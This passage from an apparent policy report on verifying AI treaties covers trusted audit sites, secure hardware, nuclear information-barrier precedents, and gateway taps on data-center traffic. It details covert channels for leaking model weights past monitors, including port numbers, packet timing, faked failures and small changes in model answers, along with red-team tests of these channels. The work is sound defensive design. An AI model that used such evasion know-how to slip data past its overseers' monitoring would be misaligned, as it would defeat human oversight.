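Whether new chips are affordable depends on where they are needed. NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data center chips in 2023, according to an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite. Replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion, and the number in use has grown since. Putting secure chips throughout the prover's data centers would therefore mean either spending on this scale or waiting for the old chips to wear out or become obsolete.

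A site with 1,000 chips would need only $30 million of hardware at the same price. Special chips would cost more each, because designing them and setting up production costs about as much for 1,000 chips as for a million. But even at 100 times the ordinary price, they would cost $3 billion, or 2.5 percent of the cost of replacing the fleet. A government that took AI risks as seriously as nuclear ones could afford that.

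The site can also be ready sooner. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with built-in guards would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unguarded ones in leading AI development, counted from when a manufacturer starts work. Adding the guards to new designs would take about 1 to 4 of those years, and the rest is the time older chips need to become uncompetitive. A trusted site can skip that wait because it only needs enough chips for itself. It could save more time by adding separate guards and enclosures to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest budgeting $10 million to $100 million for an outside team to develop a working version.

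The grants that Baker and colleagues found are near the bottom of that range. The Survival and Flourishing Fund granted $4.1 million for FlexHEG research in 2024, and Longview Philanthropy announced another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for a wider group of hardware mechanisms. More money might speed up the engineering, but it would not by itself make two states trust the result. Nuclear arms control offers better evidence about whether they would.

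### What happened with nuclear warheads

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. A state that agrees to dismantle a warhead has to show inspectors that the warhead is real without revealing how it works. Most treaties have avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers instead.

The usual proposal is an information barrier. A detector measures radiation from the object, and electronics behind the barrier compare the measurement with agreed properties or with a recording from a warhead known to be real. The inspectors see only a green or red light. The detector's raw data corresponds to the prover's weights and code, and the light corresponds to the trusted site's verdict.

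Red Pitaya's *Nuclear warhead verification* (2021) lists prototypes from the United States, from a joint project of Britain and Norway, and from the Trilateral Initiative between Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The British-Norwegian project is encouraging because a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them worked on the same device. But the two countries are allies, so their cooperation is weak evidence of whether rivals would trust such a device.

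Each device also had to satisfy both the host and the inspectors. If the host supplies it, Alexander Glaser said in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), "you can design a machine that always gives you a green light." If the inspectors supply it, the host has to worry that it records the warhead's design. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) explains that an information barrier moves the problem from the warhead to the electronics, which then need their own checks for spyware and backdoors. Glaser and Kutt's *Vintage Verification* (2018) concluded that almost 30 years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted system. Developers had found it hard to show that their devices had no hidden switches or side channels.

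Kütt and Glaser (2019) responded by using much older electronics. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, they built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1970s processor also used in early home computers and arcade games. The 6502 has only a few thousand transistors, compared with about 80 billion in an H100, so inspectors could plausibly examine all of them. Its age also makes a backdoor less likely, because its designers had no reason to add one for a warhead inspection decades later.

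The prototype used an Apple IIe computer, a standard radiation detector and a data board with an open design. Kütt and Glaser did all the analysis on the Apple, using a simple statistical test of whether two radiation patterns differ. The prototype could detect subtle differences in two to three minutes.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer device that has no processor. A neutron beam passes through an object. Different isotopes absorb neutrons at different energies, so the neutrons that get through reveal what the object contains. Earlier versions of the method recorded the whole energy spectrum, which could expose details of the object's design. The new circuit, made from separate analog components, counts only the neutrons within a few chosen energy ranges. Kowitt and colleagues describe it as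 a proof of concept.

These projects tried to make the electronics more trustworthy by making them simpler, which was possible because checking a warhead takes very little calculation. An Apple IIe can compare two radiation patterns in minutes, but no computer of that kind could re-run a training segment of 10^22 operations. The nuclear work therefore supports using simple, inspectable devices for a site's final comparison and its one-bit output, but it gives little reason to expect that rival states will ever trust the same AI chip.

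Arms control also has a more successful example of purpose-built equipment. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a system that let the United States confirm that missiles leaving a Soviet factory complied with the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Work on the system began years before the treaty was signed. Work on AI verification hardware would probably need to start similarly early.

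### Whether to keep trying

Cankaya's rule is that each state should distrust any processor it did not make at home, even after inspecting it. This implies that rival states should stop trying to build processors that both trust, and there is a good case for that. Inspectors can't prove that a complex chip has no backdoor, and the nuclear researchers failed for almost 30 years with much simpler electronics. A crash program might take years and still end with one government's experts refusing to approve the result. The same engineers could use that time to build a site that works with chips neither side fully trusts.

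Petrie and colleagues are more optimistic. They are confident that some version of their proposal is technically feasible, although they expect early versions to compromise on security. They also want FlexHEGs to do things a trusted site can't, such as enforce limits on how chips around the world operate. If an agreement needs that kind of enforcement, better shared hardware may be worth the long wait.

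For a single trusted site, the strongest reason to continue the project is the small guard processor. Even if the site relies on each state's own machines, it needs some equipment to control what passes between those machines. The simpler and easier to inspect that equipment is, the less the two sides have to argue about. A guard made on an older production line, with an open design and software small enough to prove correct, would be useful in almost any version of the site. If the project failed, the states would lose perhaps $100 million and some engineers' time.

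A jointly trusted AI chip is a much worse investment because it would be slow or impossible to inspect and would have difficulty reproducing the prover's results exactly. The two states would do better to fill the site with ordinary AI chips of the prover's type, check their results in other ways, and assume that any chip may have a backdoor. The prover can accept a chip that secretly copies the prover's weights only if the copy can't leave the building, either as a signal or inside the chip.

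## Securing the building, its staff and its connections

If neither state can rule out a backdoor in the chips, the building has to prevent secrets from leaking out. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Ordinary high-security buildings protect their owner from outsiders, but at a trusted site the people running the machines may work for the rival state.

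### An inner room and an outer room

Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier would guard and operate its computers in an inner room, and someone the prover trusts, such as the prover's own security service, would run an outer room around it. People, cables, coolant and spare parts would all have to pass through the outer room.

The outer-room staff block wired and radio signals, perhaps with a large metal enclosure called a Faraday cage. They search people leaving and watch the operators to confirm that the screens show only what they should. The verifier can still believe the verdict because the prover's staff never handle the machines alone.

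The 1,000-chip site in the earlier examples is small enough for this arrangement. With eight chips per server and four servers per rack, it needs about 31 racks, which would fit in a large classroom. The servers would draw about 1.3 megawatts at full load.

The prover controls the power and cooling for the verifier's machines. A brief voltage disturbance can make a processor skip an instruction, and a well-timed one might change a failed check into a pass. The verifier therefore needs its own power conditioning and sensors inside the inner room, and the prover has to inspect that equipment for transmitters before it goes in.

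Both states should also watch the construction, because listening devices can be built into the structure. In 1985, the United States stopped work on a new embassy in Moscow after finding such devices. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check nuclear facilities during construction to rule out hidden rooms and pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks for AI data centers. The states could convert an existing building instead, but *Verification for International AI Governance* warns that inspecting it thoroughly could offset some of the savings.

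### One audit, from delivery to destruction

**Delivery.** The equipment arrives before the data center holds any secrets. If the two states inspected a server one after the other, whoever held it last could alter it. *Verification for International AI Governance* therefore proposes a shared facility where engineers from both states examine equipment together. The verifier could deliver more servers than it needs and let the prover choose at random which ones to take apart. The verifier would then install the rest while the prover watched. After that, no equipment would leave in working order.

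**Bringing in data.** The prover brings the sampled records on encrypted drives, so the site can receive them without a network link. The 300 checkpoints in the earlier example take up 3.6 petabytes, which fits on 120 drives of 30 terabytes each. The keys travel separately, and the prover can encrypt each key so that only a particular machine can unlock it. A thief who stole the drives and the encrypted keys in transit would still need that machine's private key to read the data.

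**Operation.** The verifier's operators start the re-run while the prover's supervisors watch. The screens should show only which step is running and whether it has finished. If a program crashes, the operators can restart it or switch to another machine, but they can't read the error messages, so repairs will take longer than at an ordinary data center.

**Release of the verdict.** Because the prover controls the exits, the verifier needs proof that nobody changed a fail to a pass on the way out. A digital signature would provide it, but a tampered chip could hide stolen data in the signature. The parties could use prearranged codes instead. Before the machines receive any of the prover's data, the verifier generates two long random numbers for each verdict, one for pass and one for fail. It loads both into the site and gives the prover a labeled hash of each.

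At the agreed time, the site releases one of the two numbers. The prover hashes it to confirm that it is one of the permitted pair, so the choice of number carries only one bit. The prover can't forge a pass because it can't work out the pass number from the hash. If the prover withholds the number without invoking an agreed halt, the entry counts as failed. *Verification for International AI Governance* also suggests very simple signals, such as a flag that observers can see from far outside the building.

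**Exit checks.** Operators could wear clothing that stays at the site and be searched on the way out. Some searches will probably still miss a memory card, which can be the size of a fingernail and hold all the weights of a large model. Locked racks and sealed ports are a better defense because they leave an operator nowhere to plug in the card.

**Wiping and destruction.** Once both sides accept the verdicts, the site deletes its keys, overwrites its memory and shreds the drives. At the storage prices used earlier, 3.6 petabytes costs about $160,000, or 4 percent of the cost of the chip time for the re-run, so the parties can afford to destroy every drive after every audit. If 5 percent of the 1,000 chips failed each year, destroying them instead of returning them under warranty would cost about $1.5 million a year. Drives that might matter in a dispute should stay in a safe that opens only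 with a key from each state.

### Defenses for each leak route

The table matches the routes out of the site with defenses and gives the main weakness of each defense.

| Route | Defense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Network cables | No connection to outside networks | Signals can leave without a cable |
| A necessary incoming link | Data diode | Incoming data can trigger a backdoor |
| Verdicts | Fixed format, fixed times and a daily quota | The permitted bits can still carry secrets |
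| Radio and magnetic fields | Metal shielding and distance | Worn door seals; low-frequency magnetic fields |
| Power line | Filters and a constant load | Small, slow changes in the load |
| Sound and vibration | Heavy walls and masking noise | Pipes and ducts |
| Tampering with equipment | Cameras, seals and mixed guard teams | Someone may tamper with the cameras too |
| Staff | Searches, supervision and limits on outside contact | Memory and bribery |
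| Removed equipment | Destruction inside the site | Someone may swap a part before its destruction |

In an optical data diode, the sending end has a light source and the receiving end has only a detector, so no signal can travel back through the link. The receiver can't ask for a damaged file again, so the sender has to include extra data for repairing errors. A diode pointing inward could deliver the verifier's commitments, and a deliberately slow one pointing outward could release the verdicts. However, a diode doesn't control the content of the data that passes through it.

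If the site needs a faster outgoing link, a gateway has to remove hidden signals from message timing and headers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed such a device for monitored data centers in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus comparatively cheap parts. However, MIRI points out that data could bypass a cluster's cables even if inspectors monitored all of them.

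#### How much shielding is enough

Engineers measure shielding in decibels, where every 10 decibels cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten. Suppose a hidden transmitter can send 10,000 bits a second to a receiver outside, as in the earlier example where signal and noise were equally strong. To reduce this to the budget of 5 bits a day, the site has to cut the signal's power by a factor of about 250 million, or 84 decibels.

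Good shielded rooms provide about 100 decibels at radio frequencies, which leaves a margin of 16 decibels. A transmitter 40 times as powerful would use up that margin. A worn door seal or a badly fitted cable could too, so the prover has to keep measuring the shielding after the site opens.

Low-frequency magnetic fields pass through metal more easily, so distance is a better defense against them. Close to a small source, the power a receiver picks up falls with the sixth power of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts it by a factor of 64. To reduce the 40-bit-a-second magnetic channel described earlier to 5 bits a day, the received power has to fall by a factor of about 700,000, which means moving the receiver roughly ten times as far away. A state may have a better receiver than the researchers did, so ten times is a minimum. The outer room therefore has to be deep enough to keep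 receivers at that distance, as well as closed.

Filters can remove fast signals from the power line, but slow ones may get through. If a hidden function could set the site's hourly power use to any of 1,024 distinguishable levels, it could send 10 bits an hour, or 240 a day. To prevent this, the site could run heaters that use whatever power the computers don't, keeping the total at 1.3 megawatts. If the heaters share the computers' cooling system, the heat leaving the building stays constant too. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running at full load costs about $3,100 a day, though a busy site would spend much of that anyway.

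#### Monitoring an isolated building

Isolation makes the site harder to monitor, because the cameras can't send their pictures out either. *Verification for International AI Governance* leaves open how the two states would then make sure nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposes combining signed reports from a data center's chips with access controls and tamper-evident cameras that outside parties can check, but adds that this still needs research and precise standards.

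Remote access would suit a commercial data center better than a trusted site, where a video link could leak millions of bits a second. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a simpler model, in which inspectors check tamper-evident cameras on site. Both states could station staff nearby to review the recordings in the outer room. The cameras should show the doors and racks but not the screens, or the recordings would also have to be kept secret.

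### Who works there, and for whom

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that bribery could defeat these measures, but point out that the prover already accepts this risk in its own data centers. The risk is probably higher at a trusted site, because some of the people inside openly work for the rival and will learn the names and habits of the prover's supervisors over several months.

Requiring supervisors to work in pairs gives limited protection once a rival has recruited two of them. Suppose the prover has 20 supervisors, two of them recruited by the rival, and a randomly chosen pair covers each of three daily shifts. The two recruits would work together in one of every 190 shifts on average, or about six times a year. Teams of three would always include someone loyal until the rival recruited a third person. Drawing the members of each team from different agencies would make recruitment harder,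 since the rival would have to recruit someone from each agency.

Operators' contact with outsiders also needs limits. They could live near the site during an audit, leave their phones outside and report any approach from a stranger. These rules are tolerable for people who see only a progress bar, but they become much harsher for human assessors, whom the parties may need when an automated test can't settle a dispute.

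*Verification for International AI Governance* describes assessors who examine only the material that the prover agrees to show them, then give a one-bit judgment. Because the site can't wipe their memories afterward as it can a computer's, assessors who see moderately sensitive material might be banned for several years from working for any state or leading AI company. In the most extreme cases, they might live and work in isolation for years, though this appears unworkable in most situations. They could review the most sensitive cases at the start of their service and less sensitive ones later, so that they remain useful while what they had learned goes out of date.

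Microsoft and Huawei have set milder precedents by letting governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms. AI systems could also do some of the assessors' work, and the site could erase them afterward. In 2025, Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI would be capable and reliable enough for this. AI has become much more capable since then, but a dishonest prover could still write records designed to mislead an AI assessor.

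Who employs the staff also matters. Baker and colleagues expect provers to trust a third-party verifier, such as an international agency, more easily because it has less reason to steal. But an agency would take longer to set up and lack the intelligence services of a major state. They mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

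At a trusted site, the verifier will probably insist on staffing the inner room with its own people, since it has to trust the machines' results. Neutral staff would be more useful in jobs that both sides depend on equally, such as holding a spare key to the safe, recording who enters and presiding over disputes.

### What existing security standards provide

The two states would not have to write all the security rules from scratch. RAND, an American research organization, introduced a scale of five security levels in its 2024 study of model-weight security. The highest, SL5, is for defenses that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable states, whose expertise may be years ahead of public knowledge. RAND has since created five matching levels for algorithmic insights.

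The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls for SL5, the highest security level. The first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to prepare. More than 50 participants, including AI laboratories, data center operators and chip suppliers, are working with the task force, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is realistic only if they have already done the slow preparation.

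To secure the building, the SL5 Task Force adapts ICD 705, the directive that governs secure rooms for American intelligence agencies. It covers walls, alarms, access, soundproofing and TEMPEST, the control of electronic emissions that could reveal secrets. The task force divides a facility into red zones, which may hold protected information, and black zones, which have no network path to it. People enter through mantraps, small chambers with a door at each end. At a trusted site, the inner room would be red and the outer room black.

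These rules assume the site has a single owner. Under the adapted version, a company's chief security officer or site manager can approve the facility, and a new private clearance replaces the government one. Two rival states would need two approving officers, each able to refuse. Some detailed TEMPEST limits are also classified, so the states would have to negotiate limits that both can read and measure.

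RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is the most encouraging evidence that such a building is possible. It concludes that SL5 sites for running AI models can be built today with proven technology, using separate compartments, data diodes and mathematically verified software. The disadvantages are limited connections, restricted physical access and fixed software. A trusted site needs the first two anyway, but fixed software is a bigger obstacle because every prover's workload comes with its own code.

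*Verification for International AI Governance* was more cautious in 2025. It found that neutral sites faced security problems with no publicly known robust solution, and that the need for mutual verification would make these problems harder to solve. This is compatible with RAND's assessment, because RAND's design protects models from outside attackers and doesn't have to satisfy a rival who operates the machines.

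Ordinary data centers are a poor starting point for a secure site. A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* found that neither such data centers nor AI laboratories could stop a capable state from stealing model weights. It also warned that China, which makes most of the world's generators and transformers for data centers, might delay deliveries. A small site can prepare for delays by storing spares.

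Civilian standards are also incomplete. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that they rarely require enough control of electronic emissions outside classified sites. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft from the US standards agency, offers basic recommendations. The agenda for a NIST workshop that month (NIST, 2026) included talks on SL5 and on a RAND standard for SL3, two levels lower. The states could draw on this work to write a first specification, but they would still have to write the rules for mutual control themselves.

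### Choosing a location

States usually trust equipment on their own soil more than equipment abroad. A site could have the status of an embassy, with foreign guards inside, but *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that the host could still restrict which people and equipment reached the site, monitor signals coming out and, ultimately, take the building by force.

| Location | Main advantage | Main danger |
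|---|---|---|
| Prover's premises or territory | The weights never leave the country | The prover may tamper with the machines or seize the secret tests |
| Verifier's territory | The verifier can protect its machines and tests | The verifier may seize the weights |
| Neutral country | Neither rival controls the surroundings | The weights have to travel, and the host may be too weak to protect them |
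| Movable container | The site can come to the prover | Little space for chips, repairs or a deep outer room |

*Verification for International AI Governance* considers a neutral country one of the best overall locations for the data center. Under normal conditions, nothing would enter or leave the building without both states' consent. Spreading sites across several countries would prevent any one host from demanding concessions by threatening to close its site. A neutral location is most attractive when the verifier's tests are as sensitive as the prover's models.

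If the weights are much more valuable than the tests, the prover's own territory may be the better site, because a leak is harder to undo than a false pass. Each state would host the audits of its own workloads, and its rival would run the inner room. The verifier could ask to repeat a few less sensitive entries at a neutral site, which would make rigging the inner room riskier for the prover.

The container option comes from a proposal for military computing. Both states would inspect the chips and seal them in a shipping container. The prover could then move the container to a secret location while sensors showed that it was still sealed. The verifier might try to find the container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake and timing the disturbance in the sensor data. *Verification for International AI Governance* calls the proposal highly speculative.

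A container could also serve as a temporary trusted site. But a container with one rack of 72 chips, each only as fast as an H100, would take about four months to re-run 300 of the shorter training segments. Containers are therefore better suited to checking samples of a model's answers than large training runs.

#### Seizure and withdrawal

Wherever the site is, its secrets have to become unreadable before an attacker reaches the machines. Overwriting all the drives could take days, but deleting their encryption keys takes less than a second. The site would also have to clear the unencrypted weights from the chips' working memory. A chip with a backdoor might ignore a command to clear its memory, so the guards need a way to physically destroy the chips.

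*Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that each state might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the site's memory without the other's consent. A prover that expected to fail an audit could abuse this right to delay the result, but it would gain little time. The site could repeat the audit because the verifier would still have the commitments and the prover would still have the original records. The agreement should treat repeated wipes like a refusal to cooperate.

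The same procedure could apply when a state leaves the agreement. The verifier should not take its machines home, because hidden memory in them might hold the prover's weights. The states should agree in advance to destroy the machines at the site and decide who pays the $30 million to replace the chips. If the host instead seized 1,000 working chips, a fleet of 100,000 would grow by only 1 percent, so the equipment alone is a weak reason to break the agreement.

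States could use larger neutral data centers to make leaving more expensive. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that states might gradually move some of their ordinary computing to neutral territory, each matching the other's steps. A state that kept 10,000 of its 100,000 chips there would risk losing about $300 million of hardware if it left. It would also expose far more of its daily work than it would at a small trusted site, so this makes sense only after states have come to trust the smaller site to some extent.

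### Tests before the first real secret enters

Both states should try to break the site's security while it contains nothing valuable. Each has to test the protection it depends on, because its rival may hide flaws it finds. A verifier that discovered a leak during a joint exercise could stay silent and use it later.

The prover should first put transmitters of known strength in the inner room and measure what reaches the outside. The tests should cover radio, magnetic fields, sound and the power line, with the site both idle and at full load. The staff should then open and close the doors many times and repeat the measurements, because door seals can wear with use.

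Next, the prover should plant a dummy secret, such as an invented 500-character training method, in the record of a worthless model. The prover's own experts would then act as corrupt operators with full control of the machines and try to extract the text. A budget of 5 bits a day allows about 150 bits to leak over a 30-day exercise, in addition to what the verdicts can carry, while the text contains 4,000 bits. The site fails the test if the experts extract more than the budget and the verdicts allow.

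Other testers should try to carry dummy memory cards past the exit search. If they make 60 varied attempts and the guards catch them all, the prover can conclude with 95 percent confidence that similar attempts would succeed less than about 5 percent of the time. Fake recruiters should also offer the supervisors money, to see how many report it.

The verifier should run different tests, mixing honest entries with altered checkpoints, training runs joined from separate pieces and records containing banned data. If it submits 300 false entries and the site rejects them all, the site probably misses fewer than 1 percent of forgeries of the same kinds. The verifier's experts should also try to change a verdict from the outer room through the power supply, the cooling and the outgoing link, all of which the prover would control during a real audit.

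The two sides need to run some drills together. They should crash a server, cut the power, dispute a verdict and trigger an emergency wipe, then search the remaining equipment for the dummy secret. Each state should have the right to repeat these tests without notice after the site opens, and both should repeat the relevant ones after any major repair.

Finding good attackers will take time. A researcher interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including students, and perhaps a handful of groups that are very good at attacking hardware. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend building and piloting a system before asking the best teams to attack it, perhaps through intelligence agencies or an international competition. Intelligence agencies may hold back their best methods, so finding no leak can't rule one out.

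The parties can limit that risk by starting with less valuable secrets. After the dummy, the prover could bring a public model, then a retired one, and only later the model it most wants to protect. It could also hide new dummy methods, plausible enough for a thief to try, in some of the early records. If one turned up in the rival's research, the prover would know to stop before sending anything more valuable.

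## Letting each side check the other's machines, or replacing the site with proofs

At the guarded site, only the verifier's machines re-run the work, and the prover relies on walls, searches and filters to contain them. The two sides could instead each bring a machine, give both machines the same evidence, and release a verdict only if the answers are identical. Cankaya develops this idea in the MIRI working draft and invites experts to point out mistakes. Neither side has to trust the other's chips. The only parts both must trust are ones without digital logic, such as glass fibers and one-way optical links, which inspectors can examine far more easily than a processor.

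The machines still need a sealed and guarded room. Cankaya would prefer to put this room inside the prover's own data center, so that the prover's data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. Three racks of servers might be enough, because only a small sample of the work passes through.

### One request, from the fiber to a disputed verdict

Suppose a user asks the prover's model to summarize a contract, and the model replies with 500 tokens. The model runs on a pod of a few hundred AI chips, which can exchange data with the outside only over monitored optical fibers.

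The verifier's network tap copies the traffic on those fibers and hashes it in groups of packets. The tap has fixed circuits instead of software, so no message can reprogram it, and it doesn't work out where one request ends and the next begins. It sends out only hashes, without timestamps, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry hidden data. Both parties record when each hash arrives.

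The tap handles the user's text and the model's answer, so the prover needs to know that only hashes leave it. An optical splitter on the outgoing fiber gives the prover a copy of the signal. The simplest kind is made of glass fibers with fused cores, so light entering one fiber comes out of several. Inspectors can check it under a microscope, or swap it for a spare at short notice and take it to a laboratory. The prover checks the copied signal by recalculating every hash from its own record of the traffic, and would notice a single wrong one. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that this check makes it possible to use processors that only the verifier trusts, which is more practical than setting up an internationally trusted supply chain.

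Even if the hashes are correct, the light carrying them could hide a second message in tiny changes to its timing or wavelength. The prover's equipment therefore converts the signal into electrical bits and sends them on as new light, in batches or at random times. This equipment could alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's device, which compares it with the original.

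The prover stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list that matches ranges of hashes to particular files and requests. The verifier doesn't have to trust the manifest, because the machines in the audit room will check it.

Weeks later, the random draw picks the hashes that cover the contract request. The verifier sends this challenge into the audit room through an optical data diode. The prover uses splitters at both ends to watch for light traveling backward.

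The prover then supplies the original traffic, the manifest entries and the details needed for exact replay, and splitters send identical copies to both machines. Each machine reassembles the request from the raw traffic. It then checks the hashes, re-runs the request and tests the answer against the rules, as usual.

If the prover's machine produces a pass and the verifier's machine produces a fail, no verdict leaves the room and the parties investigate. Cankaya leaves the details to future work, but exact replay can narrow the dispute. If the model has 60 layers, a 500-token answer involves about 30,000 intermediate results, one for each layer and token. The machines can hash these results and find the first one that differs in about 15 comparisons, by halving the range each time. A third machine then has to recalculate only that step, and all of this can happen inside the room.

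If the third result supports the prover's machine, the verifier's machine was either faulty or made to fail on purpose. Deliberate failures can leak data, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree on a maximum rate of faults, like the earlier limit on unexplained failures.

### A small controller in charge of a fast chip

Each party needs a machine it trusts, but a processor simple enough for a government to fully understand can't run a large model at a useful speed. Cankaya therefore divides each party's machine into a small controller that the party trusts and a fast AI chip that it doesn't. The controller would probably be an FPGA with very simple logic, so its owner could prove the logic correct.

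In the contract example, the verifier's controller receives the request, the weights and the prover's claimed answer. It passes the request and the weights to the fast chip but withholds the answer. The chip runs the model and returns its result, which the controller compares with the claimed answer. A chip with a backdoor can't copy the claimed answer because it never receives it. The controller only has to manage data and compare bits, so the verifier can use an ordinary AI chip of the prover's type, which makes exact replay easier.

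However, the prover also supplies the inputs. If it had a backdoor in the verifier's fast chip, it could hide the answer it wanted in the text of a request for the chip to find. The verifier can make this riskier for the prover by repeating some entries on a different type of chip, or on an ordinary processor with Cankaya's emulation software. The prover would have to corrupt every type of chip that might receive the request.

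The closest existing device that Cankaya found is TrustGuard, in which a small "sentry" repeats the arithmetic of a larger, untrusted processor before letting the processor's output leave. The sentry needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code, and its developers tested it in simulation and built a prototype. This is good evidence that a small device can control the output of a much more complicated one. But TrustGuard has a single sentry that everyone must trust, whereas Cankaya's design gives each party its own.

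### The Secure Gateway Device

The scheme also depends on the taps in the prover's data centers. If the prover can get the results of forbidden work past them, that work will never reach the audit room. Cankaya and colleagues presented a detailed design for these taps at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Their Secure Gateway Device would sit where a data center's traffic enters and leaves, normally just after the point where the center decrypts incoming messages.

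The device hashes the traffic and also removes data hidden in the message headers. Each header has fields that the sender can fill in freely, such as a port number, which tells the computers which connection the message belongs to. When the data center opens a connection, its choice of port can hide about 15 bits of data. The device replaces such fields with random numbers and keeps a table of the originals so that replies still arrive. Choosing the replacements by a fixed rule would also remove the hidden data, but attackers could then predict the numbers and hijack connections.

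Neither party may choose the random numbers, because the numbers could carry a message too. Their equipment generates them jointly, by the same method as the random draw of entries. The parties prepare the numbers in bulk and use them in strict order, so they don't slow the traffic down. Both parties can check through splitters that the device used the right numbers.

The device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. The table shows the main hidden channels that Cankaya and colleagues consider. The last two rows assume a data center with 200,000 AI chips, all busy answering users.

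| Hidden channel | Capacity | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Port numbers on outgoing connections | About 15 bits per connection | Random replacement |
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | About 1,900 bits a second | A fixed number per connection |
| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high | A fixed order |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits a day | Checks for unusual failure rates |
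| Small changes to the model's answers | About 40 million bits a second | Exact replay |

The model's answers are by far the largest channel for leaks. They could carry 40 million bits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model out of the data center in under three days. This figure assumes that the re-run tolerates small rounding differences, which leaves about 0.1 bits of freedom per token. Exact replay could close most of this channel, but it doesn't work if the prover's software gives slightly different answers each time, so the taps are much less useful for such a prover.

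The hashes can also expose the prover's data if each covers too little text. When an answer is streamed one token at a time, each message may contain only one token. A typical model has only about 200,000 possible tokens, so the verifier could easily guess the message. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip built for Bitcoin mining could guess sensible sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 messages together would solve this.

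#### Cost and state of development

Storing the traffic is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues consider a center with 100,000 chips that sends 200 million tokens a second, each with about 200 bytes of formatting. A year's traffic would take up 1,260 petabytes, and the disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the data center's cost. Compressing the traffic, or storing only the tokens and rebuilding the formatting, could greatly reduce the storage needed.

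Hashing is also cheap. The same center sends about 320 gigabits a second, and twelve hashing circuits, which fit in about 13 percent of a $4,000 FPGA, can handle 410. For a demonstration, the few months of engineering would cost more than the parts. At full scale, the main difficulty would be guarding and attacking the system.

These figures describe a device that so far exists only as a schematic. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times slower than the example requires. The parts are more mature. Stock exchanges use FPGA taps to monitor trading, and researchers at Rice University have built a fast traffic cleaner from a programmable network switch. A treaty would probably need the cleaner in fixed FPGA circuits, which Cankaya says nobody has made. It is also unclear how to power the taps safely, or how one party's device could raise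 an alarm that the other could not suppress.

Engineers had begun to build parts of the wider system by the summer of 2026. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's H200 pilot as combining network taps with DiFR, a statistical method for checking a model's answers despite small differences between runs. The pilot will test the connection between recording and re-running, but a statistical check still leaves some room for hidden data. The startup Lucid Computing is running a testbed with H100 servers, and its results would be more informative than another design paper because a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

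Taps and recomputation still need much engineering work. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed, reports that Amodo graded 17 areas of this work and found that only four were active and six had not started.

#### Hidden work that stays inside

The gateway is meant to stop results from leaving. It does not limit hidden data coming in, because users can type anything. It also can't directly detect forbidden work inside the data center, so a prover could do a large hidden calculation and send out only a short answer. Cankaya and colleagues therefore say the gateway needs to be combined with separate checks of how busy the chips are.

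The verifier's device could check a server's memory with a timed test, requesting a random piece of data that should be stored there. A local read takes about 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes about 1 to 2 microseconds, so a late response suggests that the memory holds something else. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such a test can tell one server's memory from another's.

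Training is also harder to monitor than answering users, because a large training run sends enormous amounts of data between pods, while a pod that answers users can work largely by itself. The parties could put one perimeter around the whole training cluster, or tap a random sample of its internal links. Amodo is investigating whether simple splitters can reliably copy the data on the fastest of these links.

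### Deterring a cheat who must not be caught

Two hostile states will probably find weaknesses in any system this complicated. Cankaya argues that the system can work anyway, because both states want to remain in the agreement and so have to keep any cheating secret. The argument comes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who call such a cheat a covert adversary. Cheating does not pay if

P × C > G

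where P is the chance of being caught, C the cost of being caught and G the expected gain. If getting caught would cost a state ten times what it could gain, any chance of detection above 10 percent should deter it. An ordinary hacker can keep trying until something works, but a covert adversary has to succeed every time. If a prover needs 30 forbidden jobs and each carries a 5 percent risk, its chance of being caught at least once is about 79 percent.

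This is a strong argument against repeated cheating by the prover, but it is weaker if the prover can explain a failed check as an accident. If the system has a 10 percent chance of detecting a violation, but the parties can assign blame in only one in four detected cases, a violation has only a 2.5 percent chance of being detected and blamed on the prover. The penalty then has to be 40 times the gain from cheating. Treating every mismatch as cheating would be worse, because ordinary faults would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya points to the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

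#### A theft has to succeed only once

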